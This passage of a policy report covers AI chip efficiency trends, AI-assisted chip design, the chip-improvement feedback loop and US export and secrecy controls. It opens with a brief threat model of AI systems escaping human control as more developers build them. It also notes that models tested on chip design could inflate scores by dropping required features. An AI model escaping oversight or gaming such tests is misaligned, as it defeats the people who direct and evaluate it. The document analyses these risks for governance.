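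The performance effect is least reassuring about loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes human direction. The leader's own model may be the dangerous one, and a tenfold improvement in chips lets the leader train with ten times the computation for the same money. There are also more chances for a mistake when more developers can build such systems. If each of five developers had an independent 1% chance of losing control of a catastrophic system, the chance of at least one losing control would be about 5%. With a hundred developers, it would be about 63%. These probabilities are made up and real ones wouldn't be independent, but the total risk would still rise with the number of developers.

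A treaty that halts frontier training removes the performance effect. The leaders have to stop at a fixed level while better chips and software keep lowering the cost of reaching it, so anyone willing to cheat catches up. Pilz and colleagues describe the same pattern when a technology reaches a ceiling on its usefulness: the access effect continues and the leaders slowly lose their advantage. In a halt, the ceiling is legal, so an actor could pass it in secret. The first to do so would be ahead of everyone, and no stronger model would be available to defend against it. MIRI therefore has more reason to worry about efficient chips than people who expect the leaders to keep training stronger models.

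## How fast is AI hardware improving, and could a sudden jump come from design?

If energy efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate, a chip ten times as efficient as the H100 should arrive around 2029, and one a hundred times as efficient around 2036. That would give regulators years to adjust their thresholds and inspection methods. A breakthrough in design could leave them much less time, and AI models now help to design chips, including the ones they run on. The gains so far are fairly modest, at 10–15% in parts of real chips and less than a factor of two for one of the best new chips as a whole. Larger gains have been shown only in simulations or on small models.

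### The measured trends

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It calculates this by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives this rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 200 times as fast as the company's P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. A dollar therefore buys 37 times as much performance, which over nine years also comes to 49% a year.

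The growth is uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. So a twofold gain within a year is normal when a new generation arrives, and a rule meant to catch sudden jumps would have to allow for it.

Some of the differences in performance per dollar between chips come from pricing rather than design. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 in 2025, while a dollar spent on the GB300 buys 2.3 times as much. But Epoch uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and what customers pay Nvidia for the GB300, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

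The most recent estimate of the trend in energy efficiency, from Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), is two years old. At 40% a year, a tenfold gain takes 6.8 years and a hundredfold gain 13.7 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, those gains would arrive in 2029 and 2036. If software also kept improving on trend, the power needed for a given capability would fall a hundredfold in 3.2 years at this rate, compared with 2.9 years at Scher and Thiergart's rate of 1.6-fold a year.

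### Where the gains come from

Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* credits rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and specialised design for AI, with further gains from lower-precision number formats. This list doesn't show how much each factor contributes, but comparing the H100 with the GB300 gives a rough idea. The table uses Nvidia's ratings, excluding the extra speed it advertises for calculations with many zeros.

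| | H100 (2022) | GB300 (2025) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 2.6 |
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,400 W | 2.0 |
| Operations per second at 8-bit precision | 2 quadrillion | 5 quadrillion | 2.5 |
| Operations per second at the chip's lowest precision | 2 quadrillion (8-bit) | 15 quadrillion (4-bit) | 7.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4 |

At the same precision, the GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 but uses twice the power, so it does only 1.25 times as much work per joule. Using 4-bit numbers triples the GB300's speed, which raises its work per joule to 3.75 times the H100's. Lower precision therefore accounts for most of the improvement in energy efficiency over these three years.

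Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Arithmetic with fewer bits needs less circuitry, because the size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, and the chip also has less data to move. But designers can't keep reducing precision for long, because from four bits they can halve the number only twice before reaching one. Lower precision also helps training less than inference (running a finished model), because training adds up many tiny corrections that are lost when numbers are stored with few bits. Researchers have begun to train smaller models mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, so this limitation may disappear. Until it does, the power needed for secret training will probably decline more slowly than the headline trend suggests.

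Smaller transistors contributed less than the table seems to show. The GB300 joins two large pieces of silicon, each with about 104 billion transistors, or 1.3 times as many as the H100. TSMC makes both chips with versions of its five-nanometre technology. Most of the extra transistors come from using more silicon, which raises cost and power draw.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic at the lowest precision. This matters a lot for inference, because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. One read can serve many users at once, but the arithmetic units still often wait for data.

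The contribution of architecture is hardest to see between the H100 and the GB300, because both already specialise in AI. It was large between two earlier Nvidia chips, the P100 and its 2017 successor, the V100. Nvidia rated the P100 at 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the V100 at 125 trillion, although both had a 300-watt power limit and the V100 had only about 40% more transistors. The V100 had new circuits called tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one step instead of handling each multiplication as a separate instruction.

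Design has produced a sudden jump before. The V100 delivered nearly six times the performance per watt of the P100, which came out about a year earlier. Real training sped up by less, because the V100 still had to wait for memory and perform other operations. The gain was also probably unusually easy, because the P100 was based on a graphics processor, which uses much of its energy on flexibility that neural networks don't need. Today's AI chips have already eliminated much of that waste.

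### Jalapeño, a chip that AI helped to design

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is the best-documented case of AI helping to design AI hardware. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom and plans to start using it in its data centres by the end of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI tools helped the team go from initial design to tapeout (sending the finished layout to the factory) in nine months.

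OpenAI measured Jalapeño's performance on working silicon. It ran three publicly available language models on InferenceX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and compared the results with Blackwell systems from Nvidia:

| Model | Nvidia chip compared | Jalapeño's advantage per watt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times |

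These figures are each chip's peak throughput divided by its rated power, not by the power it actually drew. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but drew 550 or less in these tests, so the true ratio could be higher or lower depending on what the Nvidia chips drew. Outsiders have had some chance to check the results, since SemiAnalysis ran the benchmark with OpenAI's engineers in the lab.

AI-designed circuits explain only a small part of Jalapeño's advantage. OpenAI described these circuits in a November 2026 technical report, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives the main figures in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”*. The work began in early 2025 with GPT-4o, which was far from the best model by the time the chip was ready. AI models proposed changes to the adders, multipliers and number-conversion circuits. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.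 OpenAI estimates that the changes together cut the area of standard cells, the ready-made blocks of logic in a chip, by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. Engineers confirmed the improvements in tests of the finished chip.

If matrix units took up 10% less area, designers could fit about 11% more of them into the same space. If those units filled half the chip, the whole chip would shrink by 5%. That is useful to a company buying chips by the hundred thousand, but it can't produce a 1.5- to 1.9-fold advantage. More of that advantage probably comes from decisions about memory and data movement. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes Jalapeño as having 64 processing slices, each paired with its own share of 216 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory. The chip's memory bandwidth is 15.4 terabytes per second, nearly twice the GB300's, at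 half the rated power.

AI also helped shorten the schedule, though nobody knows how long the project would have taken without it. SemiAnalysis accepts that AI sped up the work but also credits OpenAI's spending, pragmatic design choices and strong team.

Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't design Jalapeño to train new models. But the chip is rated at 3.4 quadrillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, compared with about 2 quadrillion for an H100 at the same rated power, so someone who wrote the necessary software could probably train models on it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, also blurs the distinction between training and inference, because much of the computation is inference used to generate attempts. A treaty that exempted "inference chips" would therefore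 leave a gap.

### AI and AMD's graphics processors

OpenAI has also used its models to improve chip designs from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in graphics processors. The models rewrote the RTL code of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, then used Synopsys design software to check that each block still worked correctly and to estimate its power, performance and area (PPA). AMD's engineers had already optimised these blocks heavily. The best result was a 14% improvement in the combined PPA measure, while blocks of a future AMD general-purpose processor improved by single-digit percentages.

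AMD put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture and saved others for later versions. Unlike the Jalapeño results, the 14% figure has no published silicon measurements to support it. It also applies to the best of the selected blocks, and, as 凤凰网 notes, the whole GPU won't necessarily improve by the same amount.

The speed of the work may matter more than the size of the gain. OpenAI says that it took less than five months to make progress on those blocks that would normally take about a year, which means design went at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. Even if engineers could speed up the design of an entire chip this much, factories, memory makers and packaging plants would not speed up with them.

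The models themselves are improving quickly. OpenAI tested five of them on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processors, in 9,881 scored runs. In each run, the model had to either make an existing design faster or write a new one from a text specification. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on average when improving PicoRV32. Scores for new designs were higher still, but the models could gain an advantage there by leaving out features such as performance counters. The tests also didn't strictly limit chip area or check timing after physical layout, so they don't show that the designs would make good products.

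### Frostbite and the difference between a processor and an AI chip

Architect Labs, a startup, reports a much larger gain. Its AI agents designed a processor called Frostbite, from the instruction set to the final layout. According to the company's *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), it delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core. But Frostbite is a general-purpose processor (CPU), not an AI chip, and the reason for its efficiency mostly doesn't apply to AI.

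An ordinary processor receives a program as a list of instructions and has to work out, while running, which ones depend on each other. Frostbite uses interaction nets, which represent a program as a web of connected nodes, and runs the program by repeatedly rewriting pairs of nodes. These pairs never overlap, so the processor can rewrite them in any order or all at once and get the same answer. In one example, placing five queens on a small chessboard takes 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of dependent steps is only 262. About twelve rewrites can therefore run at once on average, without any hardware to search for them. Each value also has a single owner, so data can stay in small memories beside the circuits that use it.

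Architect Labs tested the design on 25 small programs. The agents could tune Frostbite on ten of them and saw the other fifteen only in the final evaluation. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports 6.02 times the efficiency of the rival core on the first group and 3.83 times on the second. The second figure is the better estimate of the gain on a new program, and it is still large.

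The rival is an unnamed core that executes instructions in order, similar to the small cores that phones use for background tasks. Unlike the rival, Frostbite doesn't yet exist in silicon, so all of its power figures come from models of the chip. Early models can be badly wrong. The team deleted the agents' 141-page first specification after the first circuit design showed that many of its numbers were impossible. Existing software won't run on Frostbite, so programmers would have to rewrite it in a new language.

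AI chips already have most of what makes Frostbite efficient. The calculations in a neural network follow a fixed pattern, so those that can run in parallel can be identified in advance, and AI chips leave out most of the hardware that an ordinary processor needs to find them. A fourfold gain on a CPU therefore doesn't suggest a fourfold gain on a GPU. The method of using AI agents to explore whole architectures does carry over. The agents found one that conventional engineers had largely neglected, although the idea behind it, interaction nets, dates from 1990. Architect Labs expects the same to happen with AI accelerators. Its agents have built one from an architecture they were given, but the company has not reported a comparable jump.

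### The chip-technology feedback loop

Better AI can design better chips, and better chips can train and run better AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, examines how far this chip-technology loop could go. The paper distinguishes it from a software loop, where AI improves the methods for building AI, and a chip-production loop, where robots build more factories. The chip-technology loop covers all the research behind better chips, including work at TSMC and ASML as well as design at companies such as Nvidia.

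Whether progress accelerates depends on how much hardware improves for each doubling of research. Let *R* be the total research done so far and *H* the number of FLOP per second that a dollar buys:

*H* ∝ *R*ʳ

Historical data suggest that each doubling of total research inputs has brought about five doublings of performance per dollar (*r* ≈ 5), a 32-fold gain. If that continued, a hundredfold improvement would require total research to reach only about 2.5 times its current level.

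Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to *H*. If *r* is 1, doubling the total research also doubles the workforce. The next doubling of total research needs twice as much work, so it takes the same time as the last one. If *r* is 2, the workforce quadruples, and the next doubling takes half as long. Whenever *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, until something else limits progress.

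Forethought doesn't expect *r* to stay at 5. The historical figure covers all research inputs, including laboratories, test wafers and expensive machines, and extra AI labour can't replace all of them. Gains also get harder as chips approach physical limits. Forethought's rough judgement is still that *r* would probably stay above 1, and that the chip-technology loop has about a 65% chance of being able to sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation or war. If *r* were 2, the hundredfold improvement would need ten times the research done so far instead of 2.5 times.

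Delays also limit how fast the loop can run. Training a new AI model takes about three months, but factories need months to adopt new technology and many more to make a large stock of chips. OpenAI started using GPT-4o to work on Jalapeño's circuits in early 2025 and won't deploy the chip until the end of 2026, nearly two years later. The second cycle should be quicker, since OpenAI already has a second generation of the chip well under way.

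Chip design has the shortest delays in the loop. A factory can often start printing a new design straight away, whereas a better lithography machine has to be built, shipped and installed first. Any sudden jump in hardware is therefore more likely to come from design than from fabrication, which gives some support to the separate design clause in the MIRI draft.

Once a better chip is on sale, it spreads quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips sold in the past year provide about 60% of all the computing power sold so far. A design that took over the market would therefore account for most of the world's AI computing power within about a year, even if nobody scrapped the older chips.

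### How much room is left

Physics limits how much a feedback loop can improve chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold in total if it approached Landauer's limit. Using a simple model of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu find that energy efficiency could improve by a further 50 to 1,000 times. The hypothetical hundredfold chip is therefore physically plausible without any new kind of computing, but it would use up much of the improvement still possible with current technology.

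Landauer's limit is the least heat that a device must release when it erases one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. This reduces the device's disorder, so the second law of thermodynamics requires the device to release enough heat to raise the disorder of its surroundings by at least as much. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

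An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. But each operation passes through many logic gates, and most gates discard information. If one operation erased 250 bits, the remaining room for improvement would be a factor of a million, in line with Forethought's estimate. If it erased 1,000 bits, the factor would be 250,000.

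Ordinary transistors can't come close to Landauer's limit because they need a voltage high enough to keep random thermal motion from flipping bits, and they use much of their energy charging the wires between circuits. Reversible computing would avoid the limit by never erasing information. The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, on Splitting Infinity, argues that reversible designs would be more complicated, that their errors would be harder to correct, and that the benefits would be weak on Earth, where energy is fairly cheap. Landauer's limit applies only to energy, not to how cheaply or easily a factory can make a chip.

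### Other kinds of chip

Improving the arithmetic circuits alone won't produce a tenfold jump. If they used half of a chip's power, for example, eliminating that use would only double the chip's efficiency. The rest of the power goes into moving data, controlling the chip and keeping the memory running, so designers of more radical chips mostly try to bring memory and computation together.

Neuromorphic chips store and process information in the same place, as brain cells do. The most relevant result comes from IBM's NorthPole, which keeps a model's parameters in memory on the chip. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) describes a test in which a server with 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters, using less energy and responding faster than Nvidia's GPUs. However, the comparison gave NorthPole an advantage because it used 4-bit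 numbers throughout, while the GPUs used 16-bit numbers for part of the calculation.

NorthPole also has trouble with large models. Each card has 192 megabytes of memory, so the 16 cards hold 3 gigabytes, enough for a model of 1.5 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4-bit precision and would need about 2,600 cards for its parameters alone. But NorthPole would be easier to manufacture than an H100, because it needs no HBM and IBM had it made on a 12-nanometre process, which doesn't require EUV machines. It is an inference chip, so it would help somebody without access to the most advanced factories run a model, but not train one.

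Kashif and colleagues raise a different problem for regulators, which is that a threshold in FLOP doesn't measure what many neuromorphic systems do. These systems compute with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and only when there is something to respond to. That could become a serious loophole if such systems matched large language models. So far, their standard tests are mostly small tasks such as recognising digits and gestures. NorthPole ran an ordinary language model, whose operations inspectors could count in the usual way.

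Analogue chips store each parameter as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory cell. When the chip applies a voltage, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The chip thus multiplies and adds where the parameters are already stored. The difficulties are noise, drift in the cells, and the energy needed to convert signals to digital form and back. In 2023, IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million parameters across five analogue chips. A trillion-parameter model is more than 20,000 times as large. Analogue chips don't need the smallest transistors, so they could eventually be easier to make, but they need special memory cells that few factories produce.

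Photonic chips do part of the calculation with light. In 2025, the American company Lightmatter showed that its photonic processor could run BERT, an older language model much smaller than today's, with nearly the accuracy of ordinary electronics. The processor performed about 65 trillion operations per second at around 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. This is less efficient than the H100, which performs 1.4 trillion per joule, but a first working processor can probably be improved a lot. Older factories can make the optical parts because they are much larger than modern transistors, but the processor still needs conventional chips for memory, control and signal conversion.

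Model-specific chips give up flexibility. In the extreme case, one finished model's parameters are built into the circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. Taalas, a Canadian startup, announced such a chip in early 2026 for Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. The company says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user and uses about a tenth of the power of conventional hardware. It also needs no HBM, and TSMC makes it on an older six-nanometre process. This is probably the closest any chip built so far has come to a tenfold jump. However, it can't train anything, it represents the model's parameters with very low precision, and running a different model means manufacturing a new version. Some media coverage also placed Jalapeño in this category, but SemiAnalysis calls that wrong, since Jalapeño runs many different models.

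None of these alternatives has trained a large language model. For now they would make models cheaper to use, and perhaps let more factories make the chips that run them. The draft treaty's definition of advanced chips, which starts at 28 nanometres, would cover the processes used to make NorthPole and the Taalas chip. It is more likely to miss photonic and analogue chips, because older processes can produce useful versions of both.

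## Which controls on chip-design information already exist?

American export law covers the knowledge behind some chips as well as the chips themselves. It limits which foreigners may receive that knowledge, but it leaves Americans free to develop it and mostly free to publish it. No country has a general ban on research into better AI chips, and this law is the nearest thing to one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Part 734* sets out their scope, which covers software and "technology" as well as goods. Technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, including computer-aided design files. Emailing a circuit layout abroad can therefore be an export, just like shipping chips.

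Much of what falls under the regulations can go to most countries without a licence. Whether a company needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps a list of controlled items. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and a companion entry covers the technology for developing and producing them. The companion entry applies only to information that is peculiarly responsible for the chip reaching the controlled performance. The layout of the arithmetic units would probably count, but a drawing of the chip's lid would not.

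BIS uses two formulas to decide which chips belong in the AI entry:

Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Its area of 814 square millimetres gives it a density of about 19. The strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92. Density measures efficiency per unit of area, not per watt or per dollar. A chip with a tenth of the H100's speed that drew only 7 watts would be ten times as energy-efficient, but it would score about 1,580 and fall just outside the entry.

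### Deemed exports

The deemed-export rule covers both technology and source code. Disclosing either to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, even if the person only hears about it in conversation or looks at a design. BIS treats the export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so it would treat an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

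According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a company needs a licence if it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the US and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a licence. BIS exempts lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) and certain protected individuals, such as refugees.

Suppose a company in Texas hires three engineers to work on a processor whose technology needs a licence for China but not Canada. One is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, another is a Chinese citizen with a green card, and the third grew up in China but is now a Canadian citizen on a work visa. The company needs a licence only for the first. All three may know the same things and have the same contacts in China, so the rule is a fairly crude guide to who might pass information on.

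When BIS introduced its AI-chip controls in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement, and it kept the exemption in its 2023 revision. Older entries on the control list can still apply. For example, 3E002 covers technology for processor cores that can do more than a few calculations at once, which includes many modern designs.

Companies abroad that hold controlled American technology face a similar rule when they employ people from third countries. A company can often avoid applying for a separate licence by screening the employee for substantive contacts with countries under a US arms embargo, having the employee sign a nondisclosure agreement, and keeping records for five years or the length of the job, whichever is longer. This procedure could be a starting point for controlling access to efficient chip designs.

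### Published work and open research

The regulations do not cover most information that anyone can obtain. BIS counts technology as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website. The exemption also covers manuscripts that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers with the intention of publishing them. Published patents and the content of a university's catalogue courses are also exempt.

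A separate exemption covers fundamental research, based on a principle that goes back to the Cold War. To qualify, research must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may still check a paper for the sponsor's confidential data or delay it briefly to protect a patent. If the laboratory decides to keep a result secret, the regulations apply to that result from then on.

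The exemption covers the results of research but not all of its inputs. For example, a university group might receive a foundry's process design kit under a nondisclosure agreement and use it to lay out an experimental chip. The group can publish its results, but if the regulations already applied to the kit, they still do.

Suppose an American start-up finds a way to move data around an AI chip that cuts the chip's energy use tenfold, and that the chip is fast enough to fall under 3A090.

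| What the start-up does | How US export rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Emails the layout file to a partner in China | An export that needs a licence |
| Shows the file to a Chinese citizen on a work visa in its US office | A deemed export, which needs a licence if an entry without the AI-chip exemption applies |
| Shows the file to an American competitor | Not an export |
| Submits a paper on the idea to an open conference | Outside the regulations |
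| Posts the complete RTL code on a public website | Outside the regulations |

The layout file needs a licence because it is proprietary and gives a foundry most of what it needs to make a controlled chip. The paper may contain the more important idea, but it is exempt because the start-up intends to make it public. Similarly, in the last row of the table, sending the code to one Chinese company could be a crime, but releasing it to every company in the world is legal. Exempting public information makes some sense if the aim is to keep an American lead, since companies rarely give away their most valuable designs, but it works badly if the aim is to keep a dangerous idea from spreading, because the owner can release it at any time.

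BIS has made an exception to this principle for guns. A file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver remains under the regulations even after someone posts it online. A chip layout is also a set of instructions for manufacture, so BIS could write a comparable exception for layouts of very efficient AI chips. This exception would not affect conference papers, and it would do little to restrict the spread of RTL code, which a competent team can turn into a layout.

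### Controls on design software

Nobody can design a modern chip without electronic design automation (EDA) software, so controlling that software is another way to limit who can produce a competitive design. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market. The first two are American, and Siemens EDA was the American company Mentor Graphics before Germany's Siemens bought it.

In August 2022 BIS announced a control on EDA software for chips with gate-all-around transistors. The gate switches a transistor's current on and off. In this design it surrounds the channel on every side, so less current leaks and the transistor can run at a lower voltage. The control's entry, 3D006, covers software specially designed to turn RTL code into a layout for such chips, or to optimise their power or timing. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export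 controls, had agreed to the control, and the EU adopted the same entry.

The control on design tools was narrow at first because it didn't cover FinFETs, the older kind of transistor used in Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips. A Chinese company could still license American tools to design chips like those. The control matters more now that TSMC makes gate-all-around chips in its two-nanometre generation. In September 2024, BIS also controlled the technology for developing and producing gate-all-around chips. This restricts design knowledge directly, but it depends on the type of transistor, not the finished chip's efficiency.

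A much broader restriction followed in May 2025, during a trade dispute with China. BIS told the three EDA companies by letter that they needed licences to supply chip-design software and technology to China. The letters covered ordinary design tools as well as the most advanced ones. Synopsys stopped sales in China and withdrew its financial forecasts. In early July, less than six weeks after the letters, BIS cancelled the requirement as part of a deal in which China agreed to ease its controls on rare earths.

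Such a restriction can take effect quickly because customers usually buy EDA software for a fixed term and receive a digital key that unlocks it. Since December 2024, BIS has treated a software key like the software it unlocks. If BIS imposes a licence requirement after the original sale, the seller also needs a licence to send a renewal key. A customer could therefore lose the use of its existing copy when the term ends.

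The controls are weaker for remote access. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically held that no export occurs when a foreigner uses software on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that reasoning, a foreign design team might rent controlled EDA software as an online service. The team would still need a process design kit from a foundry, and the provider could not hand over controlled technology as technical support. In November 2026, BIS narrowed this position for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but Wiley notes that the rule does not entirely overturn it.

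The summary of that November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), includes no new control aimed at EDA software. The rule did extend controls on design information to more countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that sending AI chips, or related software and technology, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the US are excluded, subject to reporting. An American chip company can therefore probably keep sharing such designs with its own team in Singapore, but it would need a licence to share them with a Singaporean firm.

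Companies that ignore export law can face serious penalties. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying EDA products and chip-design technology to a Chinese military university. The university had been on a US blacklist since 2015 because of its supercomputers, but the sales went on for years before the authorities acted.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

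BIS has put much of its recent effort into the manufacturing stage. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, although US rules bar Huawei from using TSMC. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the silicon in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) followed in January. Under this rule, BIS presumes that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres if the foundry makes it on a 16/14-nanometre process or better, or uses non-planar transistors such as FinFETs. The foundry or packaging company must then treat it as one when exporting it, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

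- The designer is "approved" or "authorised". Approved designers have passed a US government review, and the first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Broadcom. Authorised designers had to have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to reporting. Since April 2026 a designer keeps authorised status only for 180 days after applying for approval.
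- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies makes the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip reaches 30 billion at 300 square millimetres, a little over a third of the H100's area.

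Although the concern is speed, BIS explains that it counts transistors because a foundry can verify the manufacturing process and the transistor count, whereas customers may misrepresent how fast their chips are. Contracts can prevent the foundry from analysing the design file, and even with the file it can be hard to judge a chip's performance. This is a problem for the idea of leaving design research unrestricted and having inspectors approve each design before manufacture. Inspectors would need legal access to the files and would need to be better at reading them than BIS expects foundries to be.

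The transistor limit is also least effective for the chips that proponents of design restrictions worry about, because a hyper-efficient AI chip might not need many transistors to be powerful. IBM's NorthPole has about 22 billion transistors and no HBM, so it would pass. IBM is an approved designer, but a similar chip from a less trustworthy company could pass too. If that chip scored high enough, it would still legally be a controlled AI chip, but the foundry would have less reason to suspect it.

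### The November 2026 revision

The revised rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* in ETNews (2026), a South Korean technology newspaper, the rule closes the two packaging routes to designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, certain countries. These are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the countries in three groups that include China, Russia and several Gulf states. Only the route for approved or authorised designers remains open to these companies.

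The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit and having the pieces made in Taiwan or South Korea. According to ETNews, small design firms without approved status were the main users of the packaging routes, so the change will affect honest start-ups in the countries concerned most. A firm headquartered in Singapore doesn't qualify as authorised under the 2025 criteria, so it now needs US government approval or its foundry needs a licence. Chinese firms were never eligible for approval under those criteria, so a foundry licence seems to be their only option, even for a chip unrelated to AI.

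Neither version of the rule restricts what anybody may know. The Singaporean firm can hire engineers, read every paper on AI chips, finish its design and publish it in full. The US government gets involved only when a foundry wants to send the firm its chips. That is far too late for a proponent of Article VIII, since other people may have the idea by then. People who think factories are the better place for controls can cite the rule as evidence that a government can already influence which designs get made, including designs by foreigners in foreign factories.

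### Secrecy orders

Unlike export controls, secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act can stop an American from telling other Americans about an invention. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office imposes an order and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for damage an order causes.

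About 6,000 patent secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, up from a little over 5,000 in 2010. The patent office imposes about a hundred new ones in a typical year, out of around 600,000 applications. Many cover inventions that the government paid for, and only a minority apply to private inventors with no government connection. The mildest type mainly prevents disclosures that would break export law, and lets the inventor keep using the technology domestically.

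Agencies have used efficiency as a reason for review before. A 1971 list of sensitive technologies, which the Federation of American Scientists obtained, included solar cells more than 20% efficient and power converters above 70–80%. Ordinary rooftop solar panels now exceed 20%. A fixed threshold for AI chips would become outdated much faster, because their energy efficiency has been improving by about 40% a year.

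Under existing law, an agency could probably ask for a secrecy order on a patent application for a hyper-efficient chip. But the company could avoid the order by keeping the design a trade secret instead of applying for a patent, and still earn money from the chip before competitors worked out how it was done. Classification would not help much either, because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or paid for.

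### The dispute over RISC-V

RISC-V has been the main test of whether the US would restrict chip knowledge that is already public. It is an instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor understands and the binary code for each. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created it in 2010, and anyone may build a RISC-V processor without paying for a licence. The main alternatives are Arm's instruction set, which Arm licenses, and x86, which Intel and AMD control.

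Chinese companies have good reason to want an open standard such as RISC-V. In December 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm had decided not to sell its fastest Neoverse designs to Alibaba because it expected the US and UK governments to refuse export licences. Existing controls can therefore block the transfer of a detailed processor design, but no government can block RISC-V in that way, since the specification is free to download.

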